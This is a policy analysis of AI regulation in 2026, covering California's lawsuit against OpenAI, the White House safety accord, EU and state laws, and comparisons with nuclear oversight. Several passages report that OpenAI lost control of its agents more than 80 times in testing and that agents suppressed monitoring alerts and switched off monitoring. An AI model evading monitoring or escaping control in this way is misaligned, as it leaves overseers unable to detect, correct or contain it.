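On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The press has reported two claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance and that it broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers misleading statements by businesses. Both rest on much older and broader law than SB 53.

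Bonta's second claim, that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, could matter for every voluntary commitment. If a court agrees, a company could face penalties for misleading people about whether it kept a public promise, even if no law required the promise. But companies might respond by promising less.

The direct penalties look small unless the court counts violations broadly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A different count, such as one based on the number of people misled, could produce a much larger total.

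The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Either could cost the company far more than the penalties.

OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It told CBS News that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the claims.

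OpenAI looks less open given the figure of more than 80 incidents. The company had published a detailed report on the worst incident, but Bonta, who was investigating with a subpoena, says it still hasn't answered detailed questions about the others. The AI Office had also found voluntary disclosure insufficient, and American pipeline regulators learned more from orders than from voluntary cooperation.

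### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

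Under the accord, each company will monitor its models during training and use, partly to ensure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor will assess it, and a board committee will oversee both. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

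The accord sets no required level of safety and carries no legal penalty. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after very different tests.

On 3 December the signatories met officials and agreed on some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to hold the first board committee review. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these deadlines, but will learn much less about the quality of the controls unless the auditors publish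 their findings.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. They are few in number and share a reputation, like the reactor owners in INPO, but their accord lacks the ratings and regulatory backing that INPO has.

### Countries that rely on advice

Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit but in autumn 2026 still had no statute specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that asks companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties. The Japanese government gives most of its safety advice in non-binding guidelines for business. It can investigate a harmful use of AI and advise the company responsible, which resembles its approach to severe reactor accidents before 2011.

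The table compares the main European and American instruments. Illinois's law resembles New York's apart from the audits.

| Instrument | Binding? | Checkable criterion | Outside inspection | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Published training summary, but no stated level of acceptable risk | The Commission can evaluate models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
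| EU code of practice | No, but helps signatories show compliance with the Act | Each signatory sets its own risk criteria | Through the Act | None of its own | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Incident reports within 15 days | No required audits | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Incident reports within 72 hours | A state office reviews frameworks | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
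| White House accord | No | Deadlines for hiring an auditor and setting standards | An auditor that the company hires | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### AI developers and reactor owners

Firms tend to follow non-binding guidance when they need a regulator's approval, face regular inspection, employ compliance staff or fear later enforcement. All four conditions apply to reactor owners in the United States. Frontier AI developers have plenty of compliance staff and increasingly fear enforcement, but they face only weak forms of regulatory approval and inspection.

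No AI developer in the United States or the EU needs a licence to train or release a model. The authorities can step in afterwards, as the American government did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June 2026. Delay hurts the owner of a nuclear reactor, who can't run it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is satisfied, but it benefits an AI company, whose model stays on sale until officials build a case against it.

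Inspection is also much weaker for AI than for nuclear power. The NRC has inspectors at every plant, while AI regulators work mostly from documents that the companies write. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others complain that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself. The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, but an advisory panel doesn't replace inspectors who watch tests.

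Employees may report some problems that inspectors miss. SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue an employer that retaliates. The AI Office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers. An engineer on the team is more likely than a visiting inspector to know that a test environment can reach the internet, but she may keep quiet for fear of losing her job or her shares.

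Compliance staff are probably the strongest of the four pressures. Under the new laws, large developers need people to write frameworks, assess risks and file reports, and the accord adds a team to check the controls. These employees may push for precautions that managers would otherwise postpone. But AI companies' researchers often know more than the regulator does, so they may be more willing to question its advice.

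The threat of enforcement varies widely between laws. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion is considering a safeguard that would delay a new model and cost €100 million. A maximum EU fine of €600 million would justify the safeguard if the company put its chance of paying that fine at one in six or more. A New York penalty of $3 million would not justify it even if the company were certain to pay. The state laws must therefore work mainly through publicity, lawsuits by other parties, and the reluctance of large companies to break the law openly.

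AI developers now face more pressure than Texas power plants did before 2021, when winter preparation was only recommended, but far less than nuclear reactor licensees do. If the reasoning that fits these older industries also applies to AI, most large developers will probably publish adequate plans and file their reports. There is less reason to expect them to maintain costly safeguards that no one tests.

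### Whether AI suits guidance better

The best argument for non-binding guidance is that AI changes quickly. A reactor runs for decades with much the same design, while AI companies replace their leading models within months. SB 53 shows why this is a problem for binding rules. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is easy to check, but the amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough sign of how dangerous it is. If developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, dangerous models could fall below the threshold.

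Guidance is easier to revise than law, but TSA neglected its pipeline guidelines for years, and AI companies have sometimes weakened their frameworks when revising them. A law can also leave the details to a document that officials can change quickly, as the EU does with its code of practice.

AI also lacks an agreed measure of safe performance. Engineers can calculate the pressure in a reactor vessel and compare it with a limit, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control. The models may also be getting harder to measure. According to the Associated Press' account of the California lawsuit, OpenAI admitted in the autumn of 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, and that its researchers had found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

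This is a good reason not to write a numerical limit on risk into law yet, but a weaker reason to avoid rules altogether, because some precautions don't depend on measuring the model. An inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether a separate team watches the agents, and how long staff take to shut down a run in an unannounced drill. Japan's 2013 reactor standards take a similar approach to a loss of power. Companies might still meet such rules and fail in a way nobody foresaw, but the failures in July were poor containment and slow detection.

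Competition weakens non-binding guidance, because an AI company that delays a model may lose customers within weeks, a danger that reactor owners rarely face. Virkkunen sees a clear danger that companies under pressure will release products they haven't tested enough, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Companies have held back some models despite this pressure. But a binding rule would put cautious companies at less of a disadvantage, because their competitors would have to follow it too, at least within the countries that adopt it.

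### Binding rules now or later

Supporters of immediate, strict enforcement argue that companies will quickly learn whether regulators are serious about the rules. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". She wanted regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. The open letter calls for the EU to go beyond information requests and, where necessary, evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines.

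US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $250,000 per violation per day. A single violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, enough to change whether many safeguards make financial sense.

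One argument against binding rules is that a legislature that acts before anyone knows which safeguards work may force companies to spend money on the wrong ones, and the rule may be hard to repeal. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recalls that Newsom stressed the importance of getting regulation right when he vetoed SB 1047, and set up an expert group to study the subject first. On this view, the White House's AI accord lets companies find out which safeguards work before the law requires them. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's statement that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

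Offshore drilling and pipeline security developed in that order, but regulators acted only after a disaster. Anyone who wants to wait for better knowledge should therefore say what evidence would be enough, and by when. The accord contains no such standard of evidence or deadline.

Opponents also object to a patchwork of state laws. A developer may soon have to report the same incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours, while undergoing an audit in Illinois and answering questions from EU regulators. Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal standard. The patchwork objection is a sound argument for a single national law, though it does little to justify having no law until Congress agrees on one.

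Some politicians also fear driving away investment. The Los Angeles Times cites an estimate that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, which helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. A state that could lose so much investment may hesitate to enforce its laws, although the suit against OpenAI suggests California hasn't been deterred so far. The EU faces pressure from abroad. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

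The first binding AI rules came about three years after the first major American guidance, compared with an average of 15 years in the older cases. The EU and California also departed from the usual pattern by passing their laws before any AI disaster, so legislators can evidently act on a forecast. But they found it easier to agree on plans and reports than on a required level of safety, and the attacks of 2026 have not yet produced a stricter law.

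That could change in 2027. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Trump still prefers companies to police themselves, and he can veto a bill. A federal task force he announced in October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February.
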